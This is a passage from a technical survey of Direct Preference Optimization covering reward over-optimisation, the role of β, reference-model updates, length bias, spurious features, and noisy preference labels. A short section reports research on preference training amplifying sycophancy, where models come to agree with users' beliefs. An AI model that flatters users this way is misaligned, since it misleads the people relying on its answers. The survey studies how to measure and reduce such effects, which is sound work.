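where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. There is a simple reason for the square root. Suppose one multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(λr), with λ small, and rescales. The average reward rises by about λs², where s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and the KL divergence is about λ²s²/2. Eliminating λ gives a gain of s√(2·KL), which is proportional to d. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived has the same form as long as the KL budget, and not the amount of data, is what binds.

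In the fitted formula, the log term eventually bends this line downwards. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d★ = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b·d★. The curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times d★, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues put GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward and found that the formula fitted well. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, however, and the algebra shows why. At a fractional distance x from the peak, the law equals b·d★ times

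1 − x²/2 + x³/6 − …

Even 30 per cent beyond the peak, the cubic term is less than half a per cent of the peak's height. Distinguishing the two curves would therefore require runs far past the peak. The experiments support √KL as the scale for measuring drift, but they provide little evidence for the logarithm.

The formula also has no constant term, so it gives zero at d = 0, whereas the reference model already wins some comparisons before preference training. Because a and b come from the same runs that the curve describes, the law does not predict where a new model will peak.

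### Who judged, and how large the models were

Human annotators supplied the preferences in the TL;DR data, but GPT-4 judged the results. Because the true reward is unknown, some of the decline in win rate could come from differences between the annotators' preferences and GPT-4's. These differences would matter more as training pushed the model further towards what the annotators liked.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the summarisation test without this ambiguity. They used the same gold reward model to label the training pairs and to judge the trained policies, which started from Llama-3.2-3B and went through the data twice. With β = 0.01, DPO's win rate still peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined. Since the labels matched the judge's standard, the hump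 does not require biased labels. Chance patterns in a finite sample, poor coverage or the policy's limited capacity must be enough to produce it. A hump in another dataset is therefore not in itself evidence that its labels are bad.

Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models above 6.9 billion parameters, and later DPO experiments on drift have gone little further. The largest model in the experiments that follow has 12 billion parameters, and the most recent, from 2026, used models of about 3 to 4 billion. The trend from 1 to 6.9 billion suggests that larger models over-optimise less at a given setting, but it is not known whether the hump becomes negligible in the far larger models now in use.

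### The two jobs that β does

In the sweep, the KL divergence at the end of training depended clearly on β. Rafailov and colleagues suggest why a low β might do harm beyond allowing more drift. One can regard a response as a series of choices, one per token, and give each partial response a value that depends on how it might continue. Under DPO's assumptions this value is

V = β · log E[exp(v/β)],

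where v is the value after the next token and the average is over the reference model's choices. With a large β, V is close to the ordinary average of v. With a small β it is close to the maximum.

Suppose the reference model gives one possible next token a probability of 1 per cent, and the trained model wrongly values that token at 1 and all the others at 0. The error raises V by 0.03 at β = 0.5 and by 0.54 at β = 0.1. A mistake about a token that never appears in the data can therefore make the tokens leading up to it more likely. The paper offers this as an interpretation and does not test it separately.

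β also affects how fast the model learns, as Kruzhilov showed in 2026. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size βσ(−βm), so β both determines how quickly a pair loses influence as its margin grows and multiplies every update. Under plain gradient descent, halving β halves the first step.

Suppose training on a pair effectively stops when this gradient falls below some small value c. Solving βσ(−βm) = c gives the margin at which it stops:

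m = (1/β) · log(β/c − 1).

If β is 2c or less, the gradient is too small from the start and the model barely moves. The stopping margin is greatest at β ≈ 4.6c and shrinks as β increases further. Lowering β therefore lets the model drift further from the reference only down to a point, below which it stops the model from learning.

Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent and HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. The KL divergence reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. With c estimated from a denser sweep of the same kind, the formula predicts that the stopping margin at β = 0.01 is about two-thirds of the margin at β = 0.002. The ratio of the KL divergences was nearly the same, though KL divergence need not follow the margin so closely.

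Most DPO training uses Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size and so cancels a constant factor such as β. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2 and fails only at far smaller values. RMSProp, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divides gradients in much the same way, so this effect probably did not distort their sweep.

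The double role also makes it misleading to compare losses across values of β. The DPO loss depends only on the product βm. Under plain gradient descent, halving β and doubling the learning rate can leave the path of βm almost unchanged while doubling m. In one such pair of runs on the UltraFeedback dataset, Kruzhilov found nearly identical validation losses, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 percentage points.

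Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

(1/β) · log((1 + exp(−βm))/2).

This loss has the same minimum as the DPO loss, but its gradient with respect to the margin is −σ(−βm), without the extra factor of β. It is a clearer way to set up training, though Kruzhilov does not present it as a better objective. Eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 with matched learning rates showed no statistically significant difference in benchmark scores.

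The two roles help explain why papers describe β in opposite ways. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which chooses a β for each pair before training, associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller values with staying closer to the reference model, the reverse of the usual account. Its description is correct for the size of the early updates when the optimiser does not compensate. However, when preferences are not unanimous, a larger β means less drift at the optimum, so the description is wrong there.

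A large β has a drawback even when it works as intended. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) reports that a higher β made DPO more stable but seemed to limit its best accuracy, even with the learning rate tuned separately. This fits the hump, because a setting that prevents the decline may also stop the model before it reaches the peak.

### Moving the reference model

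Three later methods are meant to raise the win rate at a given amount of drift. The first, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), updates the reference model during training.

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) note that the DPO loss becomes nearly flat as a pair's margin grows. They suspect that if the chosen response lost probability early in training, as often happens, too little gradient remains to recover it, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. Their "hard" update copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals, typically every 512 steps. Their "soft" update blends the two sets of weights after every step, for example 60 per cent policy and 40 per cent old reference.

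A hard update resets every margin to zero, so each pair regains its initial weight of β/2, including pairs the model has already learned. With soft updates at 60 per cent, the reference trails the policy by only about two-thirds of one step's change, so margins stay close to zero and all pairs keep nearly their full weight. In both versions, β limits the distance from a recent copy of the model rather than from the original.

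In a test with Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, TR-DPO kept improving at KL divergences where DPO had begun to decline, and it reached a higher peak. At low KL divergence the two methods scored about the same. The KL divergence was measured from the original model, and GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, correctness and helpfulness.

Direct comparisons with DPO were less consistent. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that TR-DPO improved the win rate by 8.4 per cent over DPO for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on TL;DR. This figure is wins minus losses. With hard updates, TR-DPO won 49.4 per cent of 500 comparisons, lost 41.0 per cent and tied the rest. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points. With soft updates, the same model won 40.0 per cent and lost 47.8 per cent. At 12 billion parameters, both versions lost narrowly on TL;DR and won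 on HH-RLHF. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the update settings on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where TR-DPO won on both datasets, and those settings may not suit larger models.

The gain was clearest for the version of Llama-3-8B that its developer had not instruction-tuned. After training on UltraFeedback, its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.7 per cent with hard updates and 18.2 per cent with DPO, although the DPO score came from an earlier paper.

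A fixed reference model can also hold training back on particular pairs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, consider pairs in which the reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, even when the policy still ranks the two responses wrongly. Suppose the rejected response is more probable by 20 nats under the reference model, and training narrows the gap to 10. The policy's margin relative to the reference model is then 10 nats, and at β = 0.1 the pair's weight has fallen from 0.05 to 0.027, although the rejected response is still more probable.

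### A different β for each pair

ε-DPO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, keeps the original reference model and adjusts β pair by pair. For each pair, it asks whether training with a slightly different β would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly. Training extra models to find out would be expensive, but DPO's closed-form solution provides an estimate. If π★ is the optimal policy at β, the optimal policy at β/λ is proportional to

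π₀^(1−λ) · (π★)^λ.

Lee and colleagues apply this token by token, treating the current policy as if it were optimal. Extrapolating slightly away from the reference model approximates a smaller β, and moving slightly back towards it approximates a larger one. A preference pair gets the smaller β if the log-ratio of chosen to rejected probability increases steadily as β falls, and the larger β if it increases steadily as β rises. Otherwise its β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. All of this reuses outputs that DPO already computes.

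For whole responses, the test reduces to checking the sign of the margin m. The log-ratio at β/λ equals the reference model's log-ratio plus λm, so it increases as β falls exactly when m is positive. This holds only approximately when working token by token, but the rule broadly lowers β for pairs on which the policy has improved over its reference and raises it for pairs on which it has got worse.

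Raising β here makes the model learn more from a pair, because β acts as a multiplier, as Kruzhilov describes. Lee and colleagues say the aim is to strengthen the signal from confusing examples, which is useful when the label is correct. But a wrong label will often produce a negative margin too, and the rule would then give it more weight. The benchmark comparisons do not test for this.

The following scores are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent. β-DPO is an earlier method that adjusts β for each batch.

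| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

ε-DPO leads on two of the three measures. TR-DPO's advantage over DPO is about 9 points in raw win rate but only about 3 after the correction for length, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers.

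Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the papers that reported them, so small differences are unreliable. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model before preference training scores 22.3 in their paper and 19.1 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' paper. This 3.2-point gap is larger than ε-DPO's lead over TR-DPO with soft updates. With Mistral-7B, ε-DPO improved on DPO by 8.8 points in the length-controlled comparison but by only 0.9 on Arena-Hard, where several other methods did better.

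Lee and colleagues compared quality at equal drift by training Gemma-2-2B on HH-RLHF with four values of β and having PairRM, a small model that ranks responses, judge the results. TR-DPO drifted further than DPO or ε-DPO and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL divergence. Its gains may therefore depend on being allowed to drift far from the reference model.

### Weighting pairs by how likely the policy is to produce them

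Nguyen and colleagues trace over-optimisation to the way DPO restrains drift. Near a margin of zero, the loss is approximately

log 2 − βm/2 + β²m²/8.

The middle term pushes the margin up and the squared term limits it. If the responses came from the current policy, the gradient of the average squared margin would point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so the squared term would act as a KL penalty. But offline pairs come from the reference model or some other source. As the policy moves away from that source, the squared term acts less like a KL penalty and does less to restrain the policy on responses that the data do not contain. In a bandit problem with four responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the two gradients could point in opposing directions at low β.

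Sampling new responses during training would fix this but is expensive. Their alternative, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution with samples from another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] · [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)].

The method gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. Because this weight is computed from a product of sequence probabilities, it can become very large, so the method caps it. The printed formula takes the maximum of the weight and a constant, which would set a floor, but the text describes a cap. In tests, a cap of about 2.7 worked best, with a win rate of about 92 per cent on summarisation.

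Because the cap is so low, the weights can reduce a pair's influence far more than they can increase it. If both responses have become 5 nats less likely than under the reference model, the weight is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no influence. Since DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, more and more pairs lose their influence as training proceeds. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. In the summarisation test at β = 0.01, drift levelled off at a √KL of about 5.5, or a KL of about 30 nats, without a validation set to determine when training should stop.

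At that setting, DPO kept drifting and got worse, as did versions with an added supervised loss or a length penalty. The only other method to avoid the decline was χPO, proposed by Huang and colleagues, which penalises drift more strongly. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO instead drifted further than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate. Its benefit therefore cannot come only from keeping the policy close to the reference model.

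The gains outside summarisation were smaller. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's response to the dataset's chosen one 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for DPO, averaged over three seeds. On AlpacaEval 2 the win rates were 6.3 per cent for IS-DPO, 5.8 for DPO and 6.9 for χPO.

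## Preference data that favour longer answers

Like GPT-4, human annotators tend to prefer longer answers, but only slightly in the datasets that DPO researchers use most. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses in HH-RLHF average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps of about 4 and 3 tokens are small compared with the standard deviations in length, which are about 74 and 14 tokens.

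Park and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B on each dataset with DPO and sampled 256 answers from each model. On average, the answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data, and many had lengths well outside the usual range. A lower β produced longer answers.

### Why a small gap in length grows

Much of this growth follows from DPO's closed-form solution. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model. When reward differences are small, y beats y′ with a probability of about ½ + (r(y) − r(y′))/4. Writing |y| for the length of y in tokens, the average gap in length between chosen and rejected responses is then approximately

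Cov(r, |y|),

the covariance of reward and length over the reference model's responses. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), which to first order raises the average length by Cov(r, |y|)/β. The expected increase is therefore the gap in the data divided by β.

At β = 0.1 this gives 39 extra tokens for HH-RLHF and 27 for TL;DR, or increases of about 50 and 75 per cent. The estimate is rough because it ignores the long tail of dialogue lengths and assumes that training reaches the optimum. Still, it suggests that a gap of three or four tokens can produce most of the observed growth even if the model makes no errors about unfamiliar responses. The result is the same whether annotators like length itself or the content that comes with it. If they like the content, the longer answers would be an improvement.

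### A length penalty inside the loss

Park and colleagues changed the goal of training by replacing the reward r(y) with r(y) − α|y|, where α is the price of each token. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before. The best policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − α|y|)/β), and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π★(y)/π₀(y)) + α|y| + β · log Z.

Subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's removes Z, as in ordinary DPO, and leaves the length-regularised loss:

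−log σ(βm + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)).

The added term attributes part of the annotator's preference to length, so the policy has less left to learn from the pair. This is why a longer chosen response makes the loss smaller, even though the sign may look wrong.

With α = 0.01, β = 0.1 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term is 1, which has the same effect on the loss as 10 nats of margin. Before training, when m = 0, the loss already gives the recorded preference a probability of 73 per cent, and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.027, compared with 0.05 without the length term. If the chosen response were 100 tokens shorter, the weight would be 0.073. In the optimal policy, the penalty lowers the log-odds of a longer response by α/β = 0.1 nats per extra token, so it divides the odds of a response that is 100 tokens longer by about 22,000.

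With the penalty, the models' answers were only slightly longer than those from before preference training. GPT-4 compared these answers with the chosen responses in the data. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH-RLHF and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 favours longer answers, this comparison probably understates the penalty's benefit.

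The gain was clearer between models whose answers were equally long. Regularised models with a low β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were higher by nearly 20 per cent on HH-RLHF and 15 per cent on TL;DR. They had also drifted further from the reference model. Raising β is therefore an inefficient way to keep answers short, because it also suppresses useful changes. The paper is a poor guide to choosing α, however, because for TL;DR it gives 0.05 in the length experiment but 0.2 and 0.5 in the win-rate experiment.

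Park and colleagues also suggest that length explains why DPO's win rate peaks so early. In one run on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of the data. The win rate was highest then, and afterwards only length and KL divergence kept rising. A run with a length penalty improved steadily over two passes through the data. It finished with a higher win rate, less than 40 per cent of the KL divergence and answers about half as long.

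Rafailov and colleagues tested whether penalising length would remove the rise and fall in win rate seen in the summarisation sweep, using Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. The penalty improved length-corrected win rates, but at low KL divergence the regularised model did worse than ordinary DPO. Its win rate still fell at high divergence, and the decline may have been worse. This test covered a range of KL divergences, whereas the steady improvement on HH-RLHF came from a single setting, so length looks like one of several contributors to over-optimisation.

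### How much of the implicit reward is length

Another measure of length exploitation is how well a response's length predicts its implicit reward. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between the two for responses in the preference data, but for the trained models' own answers, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variance in implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the second regression for each model size and checkpoint, using answers to held-out prompts. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones, and it also explained more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features that predict the labels. This is compatible with a lower β producing longer answers, because a tightly constrained model changes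 less overall, even though length can make up a larger share of the change.

But these regressions probably overstate the preference for length. The log-ratio log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is a sum over tokens, and when the policy itself writes the answer, each token adds on average the KL divergence at that step, which is never negative. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a log-ratio 10 nats higher on average than a 100-token answer, even if training has changed only the choice of words. Responses from the dataset do not have this trend, which may explain part of the contrast that Park and colleagues found. The length of the answers is more direct evidence of a preference for length.

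The sum over tokens may also affect training. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, and proposes a variant that separates verbosity from the rest of a response's likelihood. The variant shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent and improved performance, especially on reasoning.

### SimPO and the average log-probability

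Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and made the reward the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. Their loss is

−log σ((β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻) − γ),

where γ is a target for how far the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length corrects a disadvantage for longer responses. At an average of −1 nat per token, a 200-token response has a log-probability of −200 and a 100-token response has one of −100. If the longer response is preferred, training on these totals has to make up a deficit of 100 nats, which pushes the model to inflate the probability of long sequences in general. With averages, both responses start at −1. DPO already removes much of the disadvantage by comparing each response with its probability under the reference model, so dividing by length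 matters most when there is no reference model.

Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the length of held-out responses and their average log-probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Without the division, a model trained from the Mistral-7B base model wrote long, repetitive text and scored 11.9 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 21.5 per cent for full SimPO and 15.1 per cent for DPO.

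However, SimPO does not correct for annotators' preference for longer answers. If long responses usually win, the loss still falls when the model makes their typical contents more likely, such as extra examples or a closing summary. SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings Meng and colleagues tested, by up to 26 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. They argue that SimPO exploits length very little, citing a length-controlled win rate that is consistently higher than the raw one. But in their own results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled rate is lower, at 32.1 per cent compared with 34.8 per cent.

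The same comparison included Park and colleagues' length penalty. Across the four settings, the penalty changed the length-controlled score by −0.6 to +2.3 points relative to DPO, while SimPO raised it by 3.8 to 6.4 points. Controlling length therefore cannot fully explain SimPO's advantage.

### Experiments that plant a misleading feature

In ordinary preference data, nobody knows how much of the preference for longer answers is due to their quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, avoided this problem by generating pairs of hotels whose true quality they controlled. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality but were correlated with it in the training pairs.

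After DPO, a language model picked the better hotel in 92 per cent of new pairs with the same correlation. Accuracy fell to 74 per cent when the correlation was suppressed and to 64 per cent when it was reversed.

To explain this, Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, up to a constant for each prompt. Consider one quality feature c and one irrelevant feature s, each scaled so that its squared difference within a pair averages 1. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average differences between chosen and rejected responses, and ρ the average product of the two differences. For small margins, training moves the weight on the irrelevant feature by

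(2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_c)/(1 − ρ²).

More pairs from the same source improve the estimates of μ_s, μ_c and ρ but do not change their values, so the model still relies on the feature. The factor 1/β has the same amplifying effect as in the estimate for length.

The paper describes a nonzero weight on the irrelevant feature as the generic outcome, but the weight is zero when μ_s = ρμ_c, that is, when the feature accompanies winning responses only as much as its correlation with quality would predict. This happens if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge quality alone, and the policy can detect everything they judge. In this setting, correlation with quality is therefore not enough to produce a nonzero weight. Either annotators must reward the feature itself, or the policy must be unable to detect some of what they judge and use the feature as a proxy for it.

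As a remedy, Moya and colleagues test tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the irrelevant features and randomly labels one response in each pair as preferred. The DPO loss on such a pair, averaged over both possible labels, is lowest when the margin is zero, so training discourages the model from distinguishing between the responses. In the simplified model, the weight on the irrelevant features falls by at least half if half the pairs are ties and the ties vary as much in those features as the other pairs do.

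On the hotel task, ties left accuracy at 92 per cent under the original correlation, and raised it to 83 per cent when the correlation was suppressed and 87 per cent when it was reversed. It is odd that accuracy was higher with the correlation reversed than suppressed, since any remaining reliance on the planted details should lower accuracy more when the correlation is reversed. A difference in difficulty between the test sets may explain this.

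In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) also tested formatting. They took pairs of safe and unsafe responses, always labelled the safe one as preferred, and inserted copies of one emoji, usually more in the safe response. They made ties by pairing a safe response with a copy that had no emojis. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the data, adding either random ties or the ties that an earlier DPO model had scored most unequally. A tie that the model already scores equally has no gradient, so including it does not change the model.

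When the unsafe response usually had more emojis, accuracy was 59.3 per cent with 500 random ties and 68.4 per cent with 500 selected ones. On a version of the hotel task, the figures were 74.6 and 92.1 per cent. Even with selected ties, the model got nearly a third of the emoji pairs wrong, although some of these errors may have occurred because unsafe text is sometimes hard to recognise.

### Agreement with the user

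Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for agreement that matches the one for length. Optimising a learned reward makes a model agree with users more often if agreement and reward covary positively across the starting model's responses. To first order, this depends on the difference in average reward between responses that endorse the user's belief and those that do not. Their analysis concerns RLHF, but DPO has the same closed-form solution.

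If β is 0.1 and agreement adds 0.1 to the reward, the share of agreeing responses rises from 50 per cent in the starting model to 73 per cent in the optimal policy. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that prevents any such increase while changing the trained policy as little as possible.

Applying such a penalty requires knowing that agreement earns extra reward, which the data may not show. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO can pass on the sycophancy of the models that wrote the responses, even when the pairs seem neutral. The paper recommends taking chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. The experiments used two model families, OLMo and Tülu, and tested trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual multiple-choice questions over several turns.

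### Correcting one proxy leaves the others

The length-regularised loss corrects for length but leaves other biases in place. At its optimum, βm equals the difference in reward minus α times the difference in length, and the difference in reward still includes any reward that annotators gave for emojis, confident wording or agreement. The penalty is also the same for a useful token as for padding, so it can make answers too short when a question needs a long one.

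Ties can counter several proxies at once if the paired responses differ in all of them, but someone has to judge that the responses are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the hotel paper, proposed evaluating responses carefully to find ties. According to the reply, this would reduce the weight on features that impress only a hurried judge, but could not correct for features that also mislead a careful one.

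Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, try to avoid having to specify the proxy. They studied language models that recommend products and found that DPO made the models recommend already popular items more often and rare ones less often. Their method clusters the training examples by the model's internal representations and penalises differences in the policy's outputs between clusters. It improved performance by an average of 17 per cent in tests where conditions differed from training. But the penalty works only if the proxy's influence varies between clusters, and it may not vary if annotators prefer longer answers to every kind of question.

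## Mislabelled preference pairs

A preference for length or agreement biases many labels in the same direction, but annotators also make scattered mistakes. *RE-PO* (2026) lists inconsistent instructions, differing expertise and low-effort feedback among the causes. The usual model assumes that each label is flipped independently with probability ε below one half. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) cite estimates that 25 to 30 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, although these estimates probably include some honest disagreement.

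### Many labels per pair, or only one

Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer one response to another and 20 per cent of labels flip. The share of labels that favour the better response is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that with unlimited data DPO fits this observed rate. The learned reward gap is therefore log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05, whereas the true gap is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. At β = 0.1 the optimal margin drops from 22 nats to 10.5. A flip rate below one half does not reverse the majority preference, so the policy still favours the better response, but too weakly.

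Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. When 20 per cent of labels are flipped, a preference held by 60 per cent of people keeps about 60 per cent of its reward gap, while one held by 99 per cent keeps only 29 per cent. No gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Because the shrinkage is uneven, lowering β can't restore every gap at once, and preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model before the flips no longer follow it exactly. One benefit of the cap is that even a unanimous preference has a finite optimal margin.

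With one label per pair, a flexible enough model can instead memorise the 26 per cent of labels that go against the majority, and DPO gives these contrary labels more weight. If the model assigns the majority's choice its true probability of 90 per cent, the weight is proportional to 0.1 for a label that agrees and 0.9 for a contrary one. The contrary labels then supply about three-quarters of the total gradient. This pulls the prediction back towards 74 per cent, unless the network has enough spare capacity to fit individual pairs, in which case it memorises the contrary labels.

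Randomly flipped labels can make a model too cautious or make it memorise mistakes, and a remedy for one problem can worsen the other.

### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ε only. Its loss is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(βm) − ε · log σ(−βm).

Since log σ(βm) − log σ(−βm) = βm, this is the ordinary DPO loss plus εβm, a penalty proportional to the margin. Leaving out the common factor β, the weight of a pair in the gradient changes from σ(−βm) to σ(−βm) − ε. It reaches zero at

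m = (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is about 22 nats for β = 0.1 and an assumed error rate of 10 per cent. Beyond that point the pair pulls its margin back, much as IPO does beyond its own target.

Smoothing stops the margin from growing without limit, but it applies the same limit to correct and incorrect labels. A model that memorises a mislabelled pair still favours the wrong response by 22 nats. With plentiful data, smoothing also further shrinks a reward gap that the flipped labels have already made too small. In the example with 20 per cent flips, cDPO with the correct ε fits a rate of 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, so the reward gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

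### A loss that is correct on average

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set out to remove the shrinkage. Write ℓ(z) for −log σ(z), so that the DPO loss on a pair is ℓ(βm). Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, uses

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(βm) − ε · ℓ(−βm)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why, let m be the margin in the direction of the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the dataset records that label, and with probability ε it records the opposite one, which changes the sign of m. Averaging the loss over the two cases gives

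[(1 − ε)² − ε²] · ℓ(βm) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(βm),

because the terms in ℓ(−βm) cancel and (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. On average over the flips, then, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels, and with unlimited data its minimum is at the true gap of 2.20.

A fixed sample is another matter. The identity used for cDPO turns the rDPO loss on one recorded label into

ℓ(βm) − εβm/(1 − 2ε).

As m grows, the first term approaches zero and the second falls without limit, so the rDPO loss has no lower bound, whereas the DPO loss cannot go below zero. The pair's weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at a 10 per cent error rate and 2 at 40 per cent. If a model is flexible enough to memorise a wrong label, rDPO keeps pushing it further in the wrong direction, so debiasing alone does not prevent overfitting.

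Collecting several labels per pair helps only if the labels disagree often enough. The rDPO loss on a pair has a finite optimum when the share of labels favouring one response lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε. In the running example, even with ten annotators per pair, eight or more would agree on about half the pairs, and the loss on those pairs would have no finite optimum.

The same condition makes it risky to overestimate the error rate. If a developer assumes a rate of 30 per cent when the true rate is 20, the upper limit is 0.7, the observed share is 0.74, and the loss has no minimum even with unlimited data. Underestimating is safer, because an assumed rate of 10 per cent still gives a partial correction, with a gap of 1.39. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in their theory and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

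Their guarantee avoids the problem of the missing lower bound by assuming that the policy's parameters stay within a fixed range. They prove that, if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a set of features and the reference model covers those features well, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as many pairs when 20 per cent of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40 per cent are.

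The missing bound did no visible harm in experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, after dropping pairs whose two reviews the sentiment classifier scored almost equally and flipping 40 per cent of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the classifier gave rDPO's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. DPO on the flipped labels scored 0.88, SLiC 0.90, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Positive sentiment alone separates nearly all of these pairs, so errors on different pairs largely cancel in the weights that affect sentiment. On HH-RLHF, with Llama-2-7B and an assumed flip rate of 10 per cent, rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51 per cent, DPO by 46 and cDPO by 39.

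There is another way to use a known error rate, which is to maximise the likelihood of the labels as recorded:

−log[(1 − ε) · σ(βm) + ε · σ(−βm)].

Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside as biased because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. But with unlimited data it is still minimised at the true reward gap, and it can't fall below −log(1 − ε). It also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. With ε = 0.1 and βm = −5, a pair's weight is about 0.05, compared with 0.99 under DPO. The loss on a single label still keeps falling as the margin grows, but a model that has learned the general pattern is pushed much less to memorise the exceptions.

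### How far anyone can identify the wrong labels

cDPO and rDPO treat all labels alike. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead give each pair its own reliability w between 0 and 1, and model the chance of the recorded label as

w · σ(βm) + (1 − w) · σ(−βm).

At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 it trains with the label reversed. If w were free for every pair, training could discount or reverse any label that conflicted with the model's preferences, so the method, RW-DPO, adds a penalty for lowering w. The penalty keeps w at exactly 1 when the label matches the model's preference or conflicts with it only mildly. It stops rising once w is small enough, so a label that conflicts strongly can be reversed completely.

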